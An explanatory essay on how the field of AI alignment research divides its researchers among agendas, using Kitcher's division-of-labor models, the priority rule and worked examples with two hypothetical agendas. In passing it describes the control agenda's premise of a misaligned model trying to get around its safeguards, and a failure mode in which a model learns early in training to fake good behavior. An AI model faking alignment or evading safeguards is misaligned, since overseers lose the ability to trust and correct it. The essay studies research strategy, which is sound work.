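# Individual Specialization and Field-Level Diversification in AI Alignment Research

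## What does it mean for a researcher to place a bet and a field to hold a portfolio?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It makes up a large part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, defines as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Nobody has yet shown that any method will align very capable systems, so researchers pursue dozens of approaches at once, many of which make sense only if particular guesses about future AI are right.

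The field as a whole has reason to try several approaches to alignment, though a single researcher usually gets further by sticking to one. Nothing guarantees that many separate choices will add up to a sensible division of researchers among the approaches.

### Agendas and what they assume

An *agenda* is a line of alignment research with its own assumptions about what the problem is and what would solve it.

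Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the components of a trained neural network compute, hoping to predict how the network will act in new situations and to detect dangerous goals by examining its internals. They assume that these computations break down into pieces that people can understand, at least with good tools.

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work humans cannot check unaided. In one approach, called debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Debate depends on the assumption that a true claim is easier to argue convincingly than a false one when the debaters are strong enough.

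Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what an idealized agent is and what would make one safe, with little reference to existing systems. People who do it tend to assume that advanced AI may look quite unlike today's models, and that general results will therefore stay useful longer than measurements of those models.

Some research agendas rest on assumptions that contradict those of other agendas. Most large AI companies practice what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behavior through further training until it does what the developers want. Arb's survey lists many assumptions behind this approach, including that progress will be smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Researchers in AI control instead assume that the model is already misaligned and is trying to get around its safeguards,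 and they look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. A researcher who chooses between the two agendas is therefore partly choosing which situation to prepare for. If the optimistic assumptions hold, much of the work on control will have been an unneeded precaution, and if they don't, iterative alignment may fail without anyone noticing.

### Who decides what gets worked on

No one decides how the field as a whole divides its effort. Researchers have a good deal of say over what they work on, even inside companies. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on." But this is one executive's description of one company, and executives can redirect effort when they want to. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI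 disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders had left. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 dated events in the field's history, treats the disbanding as the moment when scalable oversight lost its main institutional backer.

Nonprofits also choose what to work on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization most closely associated with agent foundations, turned to that work in 2013 and left technical research for communications and policy in 2024. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, built much of the AI control agenda. University groups choose their own topics too, though they are limited by their grants and graduate students.

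A decision by one of these bodies does not bind the others. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into separate, readable features, and said it would give the technique lower priority. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on this family of methods that year, and described its funders as, roughly, everyone. Either DeepMind's team or the rest may have been right, and nobody had the job of deciding for both.

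Newcomers have less freedom than established researchers to choose what they work on. Many enter through fellowships, in which an experienced mentor supervises a short project. At MATS, one of the larger programs, most fellows in the stream run by OpenAI staff work on projects that fit a mentor's existing research, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows into its own program since early 2025 to work on questions it counts among its highest safety priorities. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) collected the projects offered by four programs and called such projects "more like a bet than a menu" because each one shows how a senior person thinks a junior person should spend several months. A fairly small number of mentors therefore strongly influence where the next group of researchers starts out.

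Much of this depends on funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, dominated the field's funding for years and is still listed as a backer of many agendas. Some funders also run programs meant to draw people into neglected areas. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. In its dataset, researchers account for 29% of the events recorded since 2024, industry for 26% and governments for 24%. *A genealogy of AI safety* warns that such figures depend on what was included in the dataset, which covers recent years far more thoroughly than early ones, so they are better evidence that power over the field is dispersed than of how much each group holds.

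### How many people there are to divide

In September 2025 roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 or so on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure comes from a list of 70 organizations, with estimates based largely on their websites of how many people at each do safety work. The total for the organizations still active was 620. A similar count in 2022 found about 300. Part of the doubling is probably real, and part comes from finding people who were already in the field but hadn't been counted, since revisions to the data for past years have tended to go upward. Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. If the 2025 data's trend of 21% annual growth continued, the number would be near 750.

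These figures depend on whom one includes. Arb Research puts the teams that do post-training (shaping a model's behavior after its initial training) at more than 500 people "in some sense," nearly as many as the narrower count gives for the whole field. The qualification is fair, because much of these teams' work makes a product more pleasant to use, and whether it also counts as alignment research depends on whether one accepts the assumptions behind iterative alignment. So people who disagree about agendas will also disagree about the field's size and how lopsided it is.

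A count of organizations also misses people who study safety without working at a place known for it, and that group appears to be growing quickly. Of the 11,979 papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, 999 (8.3%) concerned AI safety, as classified by a language model from titles and abstracts. In 2019, the share across ICLR, ICML and a third conference, NeurIPS, was 0.3%. Only about 150 of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a known safety organization or funder.

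Looser definitions give much larger numbers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies some 56,000 articles worldwide. Its definition, given in *How we define AI safety*, includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects under real-world conditions. Much of that research has little to do with the agendas described above. The count of around 600 people is crude, but it is more useful for questions about the division of labor because most of those people have had to choose among those agendas.

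### Bets and portfolios

A person or organization places a *bet* by committing time or money to an agenda that may fail. That time or money is hard to recover. If the agenda fails, someone who spent three years learning to reverse-engineer neural networks keeps some general skills but cannot get the time back.

The field's *spread of effort*, or *portfolio*, is how its researchers and money are divided among agendas. Arb Research's estimates for 2025, shown below, give a rough picture of part of it.

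| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behavior through further training | More than 500 "in some sense" |
| Reverse engineering (interpretability) | Work out what computations a network's parts perform | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (interpretability) | Split a network's internal activity into readable features | 50–100 |
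| Control | Get useful work from a model presumed hostile | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study the brain circuits behind human social instincts, to adapt them for AI | 1–5 |

In some of these ranges, the top figure is ten times the bottom one. The compilers say that they are specialists in almost none of the agendas, that they spent about two hours on each entry, and that they mostly catch work that can already be written up as a paper. The rows also overlap because the same names appear under several agendas. Small differences in the table are therefore not meaningful. The difference between several hundred people and a handful is surely real, but it does not by itself show that anything is wrong, because the crowded agenda may be the better one or may need more people.

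The comparison with investment goes back at least to 2017, when Krakovna argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, different teams should work under different assumptions and accept that some of the research would come to nothing. In her account, researchers differed mainly over how closely future systems would resemble current ones. Those who expected a close resemblance ran experiments on existing systems, while those who did not worked from first principles or looked for alternative designs. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions, and so defended MIRI's controversial work, which rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also listed assumptions that she thought too few people were working on, such as that a general AI might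 consist of many separately trained modules.

The essay is now dated. Its examples are mostly reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and it does not mention large language models. The field has since moved far toward the experimental side of Krakovna's line. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundational and strategic work falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work, most of it empirical, rises to about 60%. The early percentage is based on only nine events, but few people in the field would dispute the direction of the change.

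The analogy is imperfect because an investor owns the entire portfolio and can sell one holding to buy another, whereas nobody owns the alignment portfolio and its holdings are people with their own opinions and careers. Checking that someone is working on each reasonable assumption also doesn't settle how many people should be. The advice to hedge can apply to a field or to its members. When Krakovna wrote that "we need to hedge our bets," "we" meant the field. From here on, *hedging* refers to one person or organization splitting its own effort among agendas to reduce the risk of having backed the wrong one, so a field can be thoroughly diversified even if none of its members hedges.

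### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about research priorities often confuse three questions: which agenda is most promising, where one more person would add the most, and what a particular person should do. The answers can differ, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there are only two agendas. Interpretability, the more promising one, has 100 people and a 30% chance of solving the problem, and a small theoretical agenda has five people and a 5% chance. If the two succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the field's chance of success is 1 − (0.70 × 0.95), or 33.5%.

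An average researcher who joins the field could raise interpretability's chance of success from 30% to 30.1%, or the theoretical agenda's from 5% to 6%. Joining interpretability would raise the field's overall chance by about 0.1 percentage points, while joining the theoretical agenda would raise it by 0.7 points. A researcher's *marginal value* is how much one more person adds to the field's chance of success, given where the others already work. Here it is about seven times higher in the theoretical agenda, even though that agenda is less likely to succeed.

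But researchers are better suited to some areas than others. Suppose the newcomer is an engineer who would contribute three times the average amount in interpretability and a tenth of the average in theory. The engineer would add nearly 0.3 points by joining interpretability and only 0.07 by joining theory, and so should join interpretability even though an average newcomer should not. A real decision also depends on factors the arithmetic leaves out, such as which jobs are open, who is available as a mentor, and whether the person can stand the work for ten years.

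The example also simplifies in ways that matter. Real agendas often share assumptions, so they may fail together, and some are more like parts of one solution than rival solutions. Better interpretability tools, for instance, would help people who work on oversight. Most importantly, the example assumes a value for how much one more person improves an agenda's chances. Nobody has measured this for real agendas, and the answer to the second question depends almost entirely on it. Someone who argues that interpretability is overcrowded may well be right about the next average recruit without giving the engineer a reason to leave.

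## Why can the best choice for one researcher differ from the best spread for the field?

How much one more researcher adds to an agenda depends on how quickly its chance of success rises as people join. The standard way to model this comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that scientists who each judge the evidence correctly can still divide their work badly.

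### Kitcher's model

Kitcher begins with an invented day in 1787. Just before noon, the evidence favors the old phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If all chemists follow the evidence, the whole profession works on the phlogiston theory in the morning and on the new chemistry in the afternoon. None of them has misjudged the evidence, but a ruler who wanted the right answer would have kept some chemists working on each theory all day.

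Kitcher also uses a real example, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, whether or not du Toit was being reasonable. The example is convenient because the minority turned out to be right, but Kitcher takes the same view of Joseph Priestley, who kept defending phlogiston and was wrong. His case for dividing researchers among theories therefore depends on the odds at the time, not on which theory proved right.

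To calculate with such odds, he turns from theories to methods. Some chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule, and they can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so everyone uses it, and they still haven't solved the problem.

Kitcher gives each method a *success function* (he calls it a "return function"), which is the probability that the method produces the answer when n people work on it. The probability is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling set by how good the method is. The best division of researchers for the community is the one that gives the highest total chance that some method succeeds. Kitcher also assumes that anyone can recognize a correct answer once someone finds it. That is reasonable when the answer is a molecule's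 structure, but much less so in alignment, where a method can appear to work on today's models and fail on later ones.

### A hundred researchers and two agendas

Suppose that 100 researchers must choose between agendas A and B, which cannot both be right. A is right with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.3. If an agenda is right, n researchers working on it succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/20). Each additional person removes about 5% of the remaining chance of failure, so 20 people succeed with probability 0.63 and 60 people with probability 0.95. If an agenda is wrong, it fails however many people work on it.

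With n people on A and the rest on B, the field's chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/20)).

The two terms can be added because at most one agenda is right. If everyone chooses A, the likelier agenda, n is 100 and the chance is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−5)), or 0.497. This is close to A's maximum of 0.5, so the last people to join A added almost nothing. Moving one of them to B would lower the field's chance of success through A by 0.02 percentage points and raise its chance through B by 0.98 points.

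More people should follow, but not all of them. The marginal value of a researcher is the slope of the success function, weighted by the probability that the agenda is right:

- on A, (0.5/20) × e^(−n/20)
- on B, (0.2/20) × e^(−(100 − n)/20)

As long as one of these is larger, moving somebody toward it raises the total. The best division with people on both agendas is therefore the one at which the two marginal values are equal. Setting them equal and cancelling the 20s gives

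0.5 × e^(−n/20) = 0.2 × e^(−(100 − n)/20).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln 0.5 − n/20 = ln 0.2 − 5 + n/20,

and collecting the terms in n gives

n/10 = 5 + ln(0.5/0.2) = 5.916.

So n is about 59, which leaves 41 people for B. The field's chance of success is then 0.474 from A plus 0.174 from B, or 0.648. This is a maximum because each agenda's marginal value falls as people join it, so moving people in either direction takes them from where they add more to where they add less.

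According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce reached the same condition in 1879, long before Kitcher's paper and less than a decade after economists began to reason about margins. He advised funding each line of research until its "economic urgency" equals that of the others.

| People on A / on B | Field's chance of success | Added by one more person on A (points) | Added by one more person on B (points) |
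|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 49.7% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 90 / 10 | 57.3% | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 80 / 20 | 61.7% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 70 / 30 | 64.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 59 / 41 | 64.8% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50 / 50 | 64.3% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The first ten people on B produce half of the total gain. Near the best division, the exact numbers hardly matter, and an even split is only half a point worse. If real agendas behave at all like this, leaving a plausible agenda nearly empty is a much worse mistake than giving it 30 people instead of 40.

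### Believing in one agenda and working on another

A researcher can think approach A is two and a half times as likely to be right as approach B and still do more good by working on B. When 80 people are working on A and 20 on B, the next person adds eight times as much by joining B. The newcomer can do this without accepting B's assumptions or pretending to, because the choice depends only on the odds and on how the other hundred people are divided.

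Scientists can believe the better theory while pursuing the worse one, but Kitcher thinks this does not resolve the conflict between a scientist's interests and the field's. A person who only wants to hold true beliefs has good reason to pursue the likelier theory, since work on a false one will probably lead to more false beliefs. Working on the less likely theory starts to make sense once the person wants the community to find the answer, no matter who finds it. Kitcher calls such people altruistically rational and doubts that many scientists are. The term may fit alignment researchers better than chemists, because a researcher who fears a disaster has an obvious interest in somebody preventing it. Still, alignment researchers want jobs and recognition too. Scientists who competed for credit, or who disagreed about the odds, would also split between the two agendas, though not necessarily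 59 to 41.

The number of researchers working on an approach is therefore poor evidence of how promising they think it is. In the best division, 41% of the researchers work on B, and all of them may think A is more likely to succeed.

### When everyone belongs on A

Sometimes the crowd is right. Kitcher's general solution, for N people, ceilings p₁ and p₂, and a rate k at which both methods respond to effort (1/20 in the example), is

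n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

The best spread for the field divides researchers between the two methods only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Otherwise, even the first person on the weaker method would add less than the last person on the stronger one.

With the example's numbers, this happens in a field of about 18 people or fewer. A small field has not yet used up the easy progress on A, and should finish doing so before it starts on B. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, draws the same lesson from Kitcher's model, that a community too small to exhaust the better method should concentrate on it. Beyond 18, newcomers should divide evenly, so that A keeps a lead of about 18 people however large the field becomes. (That tidy rule holds only because A and B respond to effort at the same rate.)

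The other case is when B is very unlikely to be right. In a field of 100, the best spread assigns nobody to B if its probability of being right is below 0.5 × e^(−5), or about 0.3%. Many agendas that most researchers consider long shots would exceed this threshold. It is so low because the example assumes that 100 people come close to exhausting A, which may be quite wrong for a real agenda.

### How much depends on the success functions

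The success function in the example has *diminishing returns*: each further researcher on an agenda adds less than the one before. Kitcher admits that this may not be realistic, and also tries an S-shaped function, in which progress is slow until enough people have gathered, then fast, then slow again. The best division then depends on how many people it takes to reach a method's ceiling. If fewer than half the community can do it, the community should divide, since it can get everything out of both methods. If it takes the entire community or more, everyone should work on the better method. In between, it can still be better to send some people to the weaker method once the stronger one is near its ceiling. In *The simple economics of research portfolios*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin similarly argue that parallel projects need not be wasteful, unless the returns to adding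 people to one project increase so much that they outweigh the benefit of diversifying. An agenda that produces almost nothing below a minimum scale is a case of this kind, and a lone newcomer may add nothing to it, however neglected it is.

Even when returns diminish throughout, how quickly they diminish matters a great deal. Suppose A and B each need five times as many people to make the same progress, so that n researchers deliver a correct agenda with probability 1 − e^(−n/100). The best division is then 96 researchers on A and 4 on B, which gives a 31.6% chance of success, the same to the nearest tenth of a point as putting everyone on A.

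Mistakes about which agenda is right can do much less harm. If the researchers thought B's probability was 0.05 when it should have been 0.2, they would put 73 people on A and 27 on B, and the field's chance would fall from 64.8% to 63.5%. People in alignment argue a lot about which assumptions are true, but in this model it would often be more useful to know whether the fiftieth person on an agenda still gets anything done.

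Nobody can look up these success functions, and Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that it is not even clear what an objective one would be. For example, phlogiston chemists never had any chance of finding the true principles of chemical reactions, and the supporters of DNA as the molecule of heredity were right all along. A probability strictly between zero and one must therefore describe people's beliefs about an approach, and those beliefs will differ. This seems right, and it applies to the 0.5 and 0.2 above, which are degrees of belief that all 100 researchers happen to share.

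Muldoon and Weisberg also simulated what happens when researchers lack the information that Kitcher's model assumes they have. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a 35-by-35 grid and had each choose the project where they would add the most. One of the two projects was harder, meaning it needed more people. With full information, most of the scientists worked on the harder project, as they should have. When each scientist could see only colleagues within 12 units, most chose the easier project, and when the distance fell below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues underestimates how many people already work on the easier project, and so overestimates what one more person would add there.

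Disagreement about how easy the projects were did less damage. When the scientists could see where everyone worked but disagreed in this way, between 1% and 12% of them ended up on the wrong project, depending on how widely their beliefs varied and how different the projects were. In the two-agenda example, the field would lose about one percentage point if 12 people out of 100 were misplaced. Not knowing where others work looks like the more serious problem. Surveys can help with that because alignment is a small field, but estimates as rough as Arb Research's would still leave a newcomer with plenty of room for error.

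### When agendas overlap

The example assumes that A and B cannot both be right, which favors dividing people between them. If they were independent, both would sometimes be right and some effort would be redundant. The best division would shift to 64 and 36, with a 56.6% chance of success. If B could be right only when A was also right, nobody should work on B, because it would offer no protection when A is wrong, and work on A could succeed in every case where work on B could, as well as in others.

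It matters whether two agendas would fail for the same reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) judged which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a model that learns early in training to fake its good behavior. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses, so a researcher who moves from human ratings to AI ratings does little to diversify the field. Debate and representation engineering (finding and altering a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty) clearly share only one, the risk that a model generalizes badly from its alignment training.

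Dung and Mai conclude that a technique whose failures are unlike those of the leading techniques often deserves priority even if it is more likely to fail. This is another form of the argument for B, but it starts from a different situation. Kitcher's chemists need one method to work, while Dung and Mai imagine developers using several safeguards on the same system. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten cases if they always failed together. Dung and Mai's table records two people's judgments, which they call exploratory, so individual entries could easily be wrong. The general pattern is more believable because the three techniques that share weaknesses all train the same kind of model on feedback.

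The model also leaves out that agendas can help each other. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) think Kitcher's approach suits races with a definite finish, like the race to find the structure of DNA, but that most science isn't like that. They describe one group of chemists who made artificial DNA bases, a second who built them into a strand, and a third who computed the properties of the resulting molecules. None of these groups was a backup for the others. Much alignment work is similar, and in those cases the value of a researcher on agenda B includes whatever the people on agenda A can use.

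### Personal fit

Kitcher treats researchers as interchangeable and notes that he left out differences in talent and interest. With these included, a person should join A if their productivity on A relative to B is greater than an average newcomer's marginal value on B relative to A. With 70 people on A and 30 on B, an average newcomer adds three times as much on B, so someone who is more than three times as productive on A should join A. At 80 and 20 the threshold is eight, and at 90 and 10 it is about 22. The engineer in the earlier example, who was thirty times as productive in interpretability as in theory, would belong on A in all these cases, and on B only if B were almost empty.

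When the field is split 59 to 41 between agendas A and B, the threshold is one. In a field divided this well, people should do what they are relatively best at, and "work on what is neglected" is no longer useful advice. The worse the division, the more personal fit a researcher should be ready to give up. Only the ratio of a researcher's abilities at the two agendas matters, so someone who is better than everybody else at both may still belong on B.

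How well a researcher fits an agenda depends partly on their past choices. Viola points out that moving a scientist from one method to another always involves some loss, and concludes that a community should adjust how it divides scientists among methods mainly through training and hiring. The argument for joining a neglected agenda is therefore strongest for people who have not yet specialized.

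Taking a job can also keep someone else out of it. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine two people who see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would be the better rescuer, but Jacinta wants to be the one who helps and jumps in first. A researcher who takes the only opening on a small agenda from a better candidate does the same thing. The table's figure for adding one person to B does not apply in that case, because the job would have been filled anyway.

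### Why the field gains little from cautious researchers

A researcher who works only on B has a 0.8 probability of spending years on an agenda that was wrong from the start. Splitting the working week between A and B lowers the probability of having backed only wrong agendas to 0.3, but it can also reduce how much the researcher adds to the field's chance of success. Suppose that 80 people are already on A and 20 on B, and that half a week's work is worth exactly half as much as a full week's. A full-time researcher on B then adds 0.36 points to the field's chance, while one who splits the week adds about 0.20.

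Splitting the week appeals only to someone who is cautious about the difference they personally make. A general dislike of risk does not justify it, because the field in the example either succeeds or fails, and anyone who prefers success should prefer the option that makes it more probable, however cautious they are. Greaves and colleagues argue that caution about personal impact conflicts with wanting things to go well, and show that it can make a group certain to do worse.

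In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky project of their own, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work, so if both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both choose the safe project to be sure of saving someone themselves, they also save four lives but do the harm twice. Rival research agendas resemble the risky projects, since one can be right only where the other is wrong.

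Greaves and colleagues do not say that it is always wrong to care about making a difference oneself, and they leave room for other motives, such as wanting a meaningful life. But a person who insists on being fairly sure of making a difference will struggle in this field, because even with the best division of researchers, adding one more turns failure into success in about one in 800 cases.

There are better reasons for one person to try several agendas than reducing variance. A student may do it to find out where their talents lie. The director of a large laboratory has a different reason to spread people across agendas. If the field is split 59 to 41 between two agendas and the director has forty more people to place, the field does best when twenty join each, because forty people, unlike one, are enough to cause diminishing returns in whichever agenda they join.

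## Do independent choices add up to a good spread?

A laboratory director can assign twenty people to each of two agendas, but nobody can assign researchers across the whole field. How close the field comes to the best division depends on what researchers want and know. In the example of 100 researchers, where agenda A is right with probability 0.5 and agenda B with probability 0.2, the best division is 59 on A and 41 on B.

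### Four ways to choose without a planner

Altruists could reach the best division by themselves if they arrived one at a time, saw where the others worked, and joined the agenda where they would add more. The first 19 would join A, and the rest would alternate between B and A, ending with 59 on A and 41 on B. Because returns diminish on both agendas, making the best choice at each step also gives the best total.

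Researchers who want credit do a little worse. Kitcher imagines a community of "ruthless egoists" in which everyone wants the prize for solving the problem, and all the people using the successful method have an equal chance of getting it. Choosing a method is then like buying a lottery ticket. A's lottery is likelier to pay out, but more people hold tickets for it. Researchers keep switching until a ticket is worth about the same on either side:

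0.5 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) / n = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/20)) / (100 − n).

No neat formula gives n, but trying whole numbers shows that nobody gains by switching when 79 people are on A and 21 are on B. Someone on A has a 0.490/79 = 0.621% chance at the prize, which would fall to 0.606% on B. Someone on B has a 0.130/21 = 0.619% chance, which would fall to 0.614% on A. The field's chance is 0.490 + 0.130 = 0.620.

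(Kitcher offers a shortcut, p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), which would put 71 people on A. It holds only if each group is almost certain to succeed when its method is right, and here 29 people on B would still fail 23% of the time.)

Finally, researchers might ignore both the crowd and the prize, and work on whichever agenda they personally believe in. For that to produce any division, they have to disagree, so 0.5 and 0.2 now stand for the odds a well-informed outsider would give. If 70 people favor A and 30 favor B, the field's chance is

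0.5 × (1 − e^(−3.5)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) = 0.485 + 0.155 = 0.640.

If 98 favor A and two favor B, it is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−4.9)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 0.496 + 0.019 = 0.515.

| How researchers choose | People on A / on B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists, in turn | 59 / 41 | 64.8% |
| Personal favorites, varied opinion | 70 / 30 | 64.0% |
| Equal shares of credit | 79 / 21 | 62.0% |
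| Personal favorites, near-agreement | 98 / 2 | 51.5% |

Following one's own convictions beats competing for credit as long as between 40 and 78 of the 100 people favor A. But nothing keeps the number in that range. Altruists and credit seekers have a reason to leave A when it gets crowded, while people who chose A only because they believe in it do not.

Researchers also have to disagree a surprising amount for 30 of them to choose B. Suppose each researcher estimates how many times more likely A is to be right than B, and the estimates follow a lognormal distribution around the correct answer, 2.5. If a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6, only two people in a hundred will favor B. For 30 to favor it, the typical error has to be nearly a factor of six. A field of convinced specialists can therefore do better when its members are worse at judging the odds, though it would be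 unwise to rely on such errors.

### Where sharing credit goes wrong

Credit seekers crowd onto A because they consider their average share of its success, while the field benefits only from what each of them adds. With 79 people on A and 21 on B, the next person to join A would get a 0.61% chance at the prize but raise the field's chance by only 0.05 percentage points. Nearly all of the newcomer's chance is taken from the 79 people already there. The same person would add 0.34 points by joining B.

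Still, competition captures about four-fifths of what the field could gain over putting everyone on A. It does much worse when an agenda has a minimum scale. Suppose success follows Kitcher's S-shaped function, so that n people on a correct agenda succeed with probability 3n²/625 − 2n³/15,625, which reaches certainty at 25 people. With all 100 on A, each has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize, while anyone who moved to B alone would have a 0.09% chance. So nobody moves, and the field's chance of success stays at 50%.

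If seven people moved from A to B together, they would gain, and others would follow until the division was 72 to 28 and the field's chance of success was 70%. Kitcher concludes that a community may benefit from some "local autocracy," in which the head of a laboratory can take graduate students along to a new method. An altruist would switch alone in this case, because the hundredth person on A adds nothing and the first on B adds at least something.

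### Strevens and the priority rule

Kitcher's prize is a simplified version of the *priority rule*, the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule looks unfair to a scientist who worked just as hard and finished a week later. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains it as a way of dividing resources among research programs to benefit society as much as possible.

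Strevens starts from the claim that a second discovery of the same thing is worth almost nothing. Once one group has found a vaccine, society gains little when another group finds it again. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains the next step by comparing two schemes. Under one, society rewards every program for its expected achievements, even if a rival gets there first, while under the other, the priority rule, it rewards only the winner. Scientists divide themselves among programs under both schemes, since a crowded program has less to offer a newcomer. But under the priority rule, more of them join the stronger program, because they must allow for the chance that it will beat the weaker one. Strevens thinks society should want this, because the weaker program is useful mainly when the stronger one fails.

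In the two-agenda example, A and B cannot both be right, so they never race each other to an answer. The effect appears if their chances of success are made independent. The best division of scientists is then 64 to 36. Scientists who earn credit for whatever they add to their own agenda's chance, regardless of the other agenda, divide 59 to 41. If they earn this credit only when their agenda succeeds first, and a coin toss decides the order when both succeed, they divide about 61 to 39.

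The priority rule therefore moves people in the direction Strevens describes, but it raises the field's chance only from 56.55% to 56.62%, where the maximum is 56.65%. Rewarding people for what they add instead of giving them equal shares makes more difference, since equal shares without a priority rule would give 55.7%.

Kitcher shows that ambition can divide a community among approaches, sometimes in close to the best way, but he does not recommend a particular way of awarding credit. Strevens argues that a custom scientists already follow does better than the alternatives. In his account, scientists on the winning program also earn credit in proportion to their contribution, whereas Kitcher's chemists all have the same chance.

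Romero objects that the first team to announce a discovery may be wrong. Peer reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, so a scientist can get credit before anyone knows whether the finding is real. In one large attempt to repeat published psychology experiments, only about 39% of the findings were reproduced. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11% of them. A second team that gets the same result therefore contributes a great deal, but it receives almost no credit under the priority rule. The objection is serious for alignment, where success is hard to recognize and a second safeguard can be valuable even if the first one works.

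In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider point out that individual scientists credit whomever they happen to associate with a discovery, and prestige builds up from these separate decisions. For example, Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but few people heard of it, and John Bell got the recognition after finding the same flaw in 1964. If well-connected people can expect more credit for the same discovery, the priority rule doesn't give all researchers the same incentives, and Rubin and Schneider argue that this can push the division of labor away from the best one.

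### How much a field can lose

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren found a limit to the damage that competition for credit can do. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, describe their model. Each project j has an importance w_j, and researcher i would succeed at it with probability p_ij, independently of everyone else. A project counts once, however many people succeed at it, so the value of a division is

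W = Σ w_j × (1 − Π(1 − p_ij)),

where the sum runs over projects and the product over the researchers working on project j. The people who succeed at a project share its importance equally as credit.

Kleinberg and Oren proved that if nobody can gain by switching projects, W is at least half of its best possible value, even when researchers differ in ability. For n identical researchers, the best possible value is at most 2 − 1/n times the actual one, and some cases reach this limit. For example, suppose 100 researchers are certain to succeed at whatever they try, one project is worth 100, and many others are worth 1 each. If everyone works on the big project, each researcher gets 100/100 = 1 unit of credit and has no reason to leave. The field then produces 100, but it could have produced 199 with one person on the big project and 99 on separate small ones.

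Everyone's expected credit adds up to W, and nobody expects less credit than the value they add. In a stable division S, no researcher can gain by moving alone to their place in the best division O, so each already expects at least as much credit as the value they would add by moving. Because returns diminish, those added values total at least W(O) − W(S). Therefore W(S) ≥ W(O) − W(S), so W(O) is at most twice W(S).

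The same reasoning applies to the credit seekers in the two-agenda example, who lose only about 4% of the best chance. However, a factor of two is a weak guarantee, because it would still hold if a field that could have had a 60% chance of preventing a disaster had only a 30% chance.

The spread of projects depends heavily on how people share credit. Carmon and colleagues point out that when two groups publish the same result at about the same time, each gets more than half the credit, since later papers tend to cite both. But if everyone who succeeds gets full credit, the limit disappears. If 100 researchers can choose among 100 projects at which they are certain to succeed, and one project is very slightly more important than the rest, they will all choose that one. The field then produces about a hundredth of what it could.

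Assigning credit in a way that looks unfair, such as rewarding some projects beyond their importance, can restore the best division. In the two-agenda example, if success through B earned 1.9 times as much credit as success through A, the credit seekers would settle at 59 to 41.

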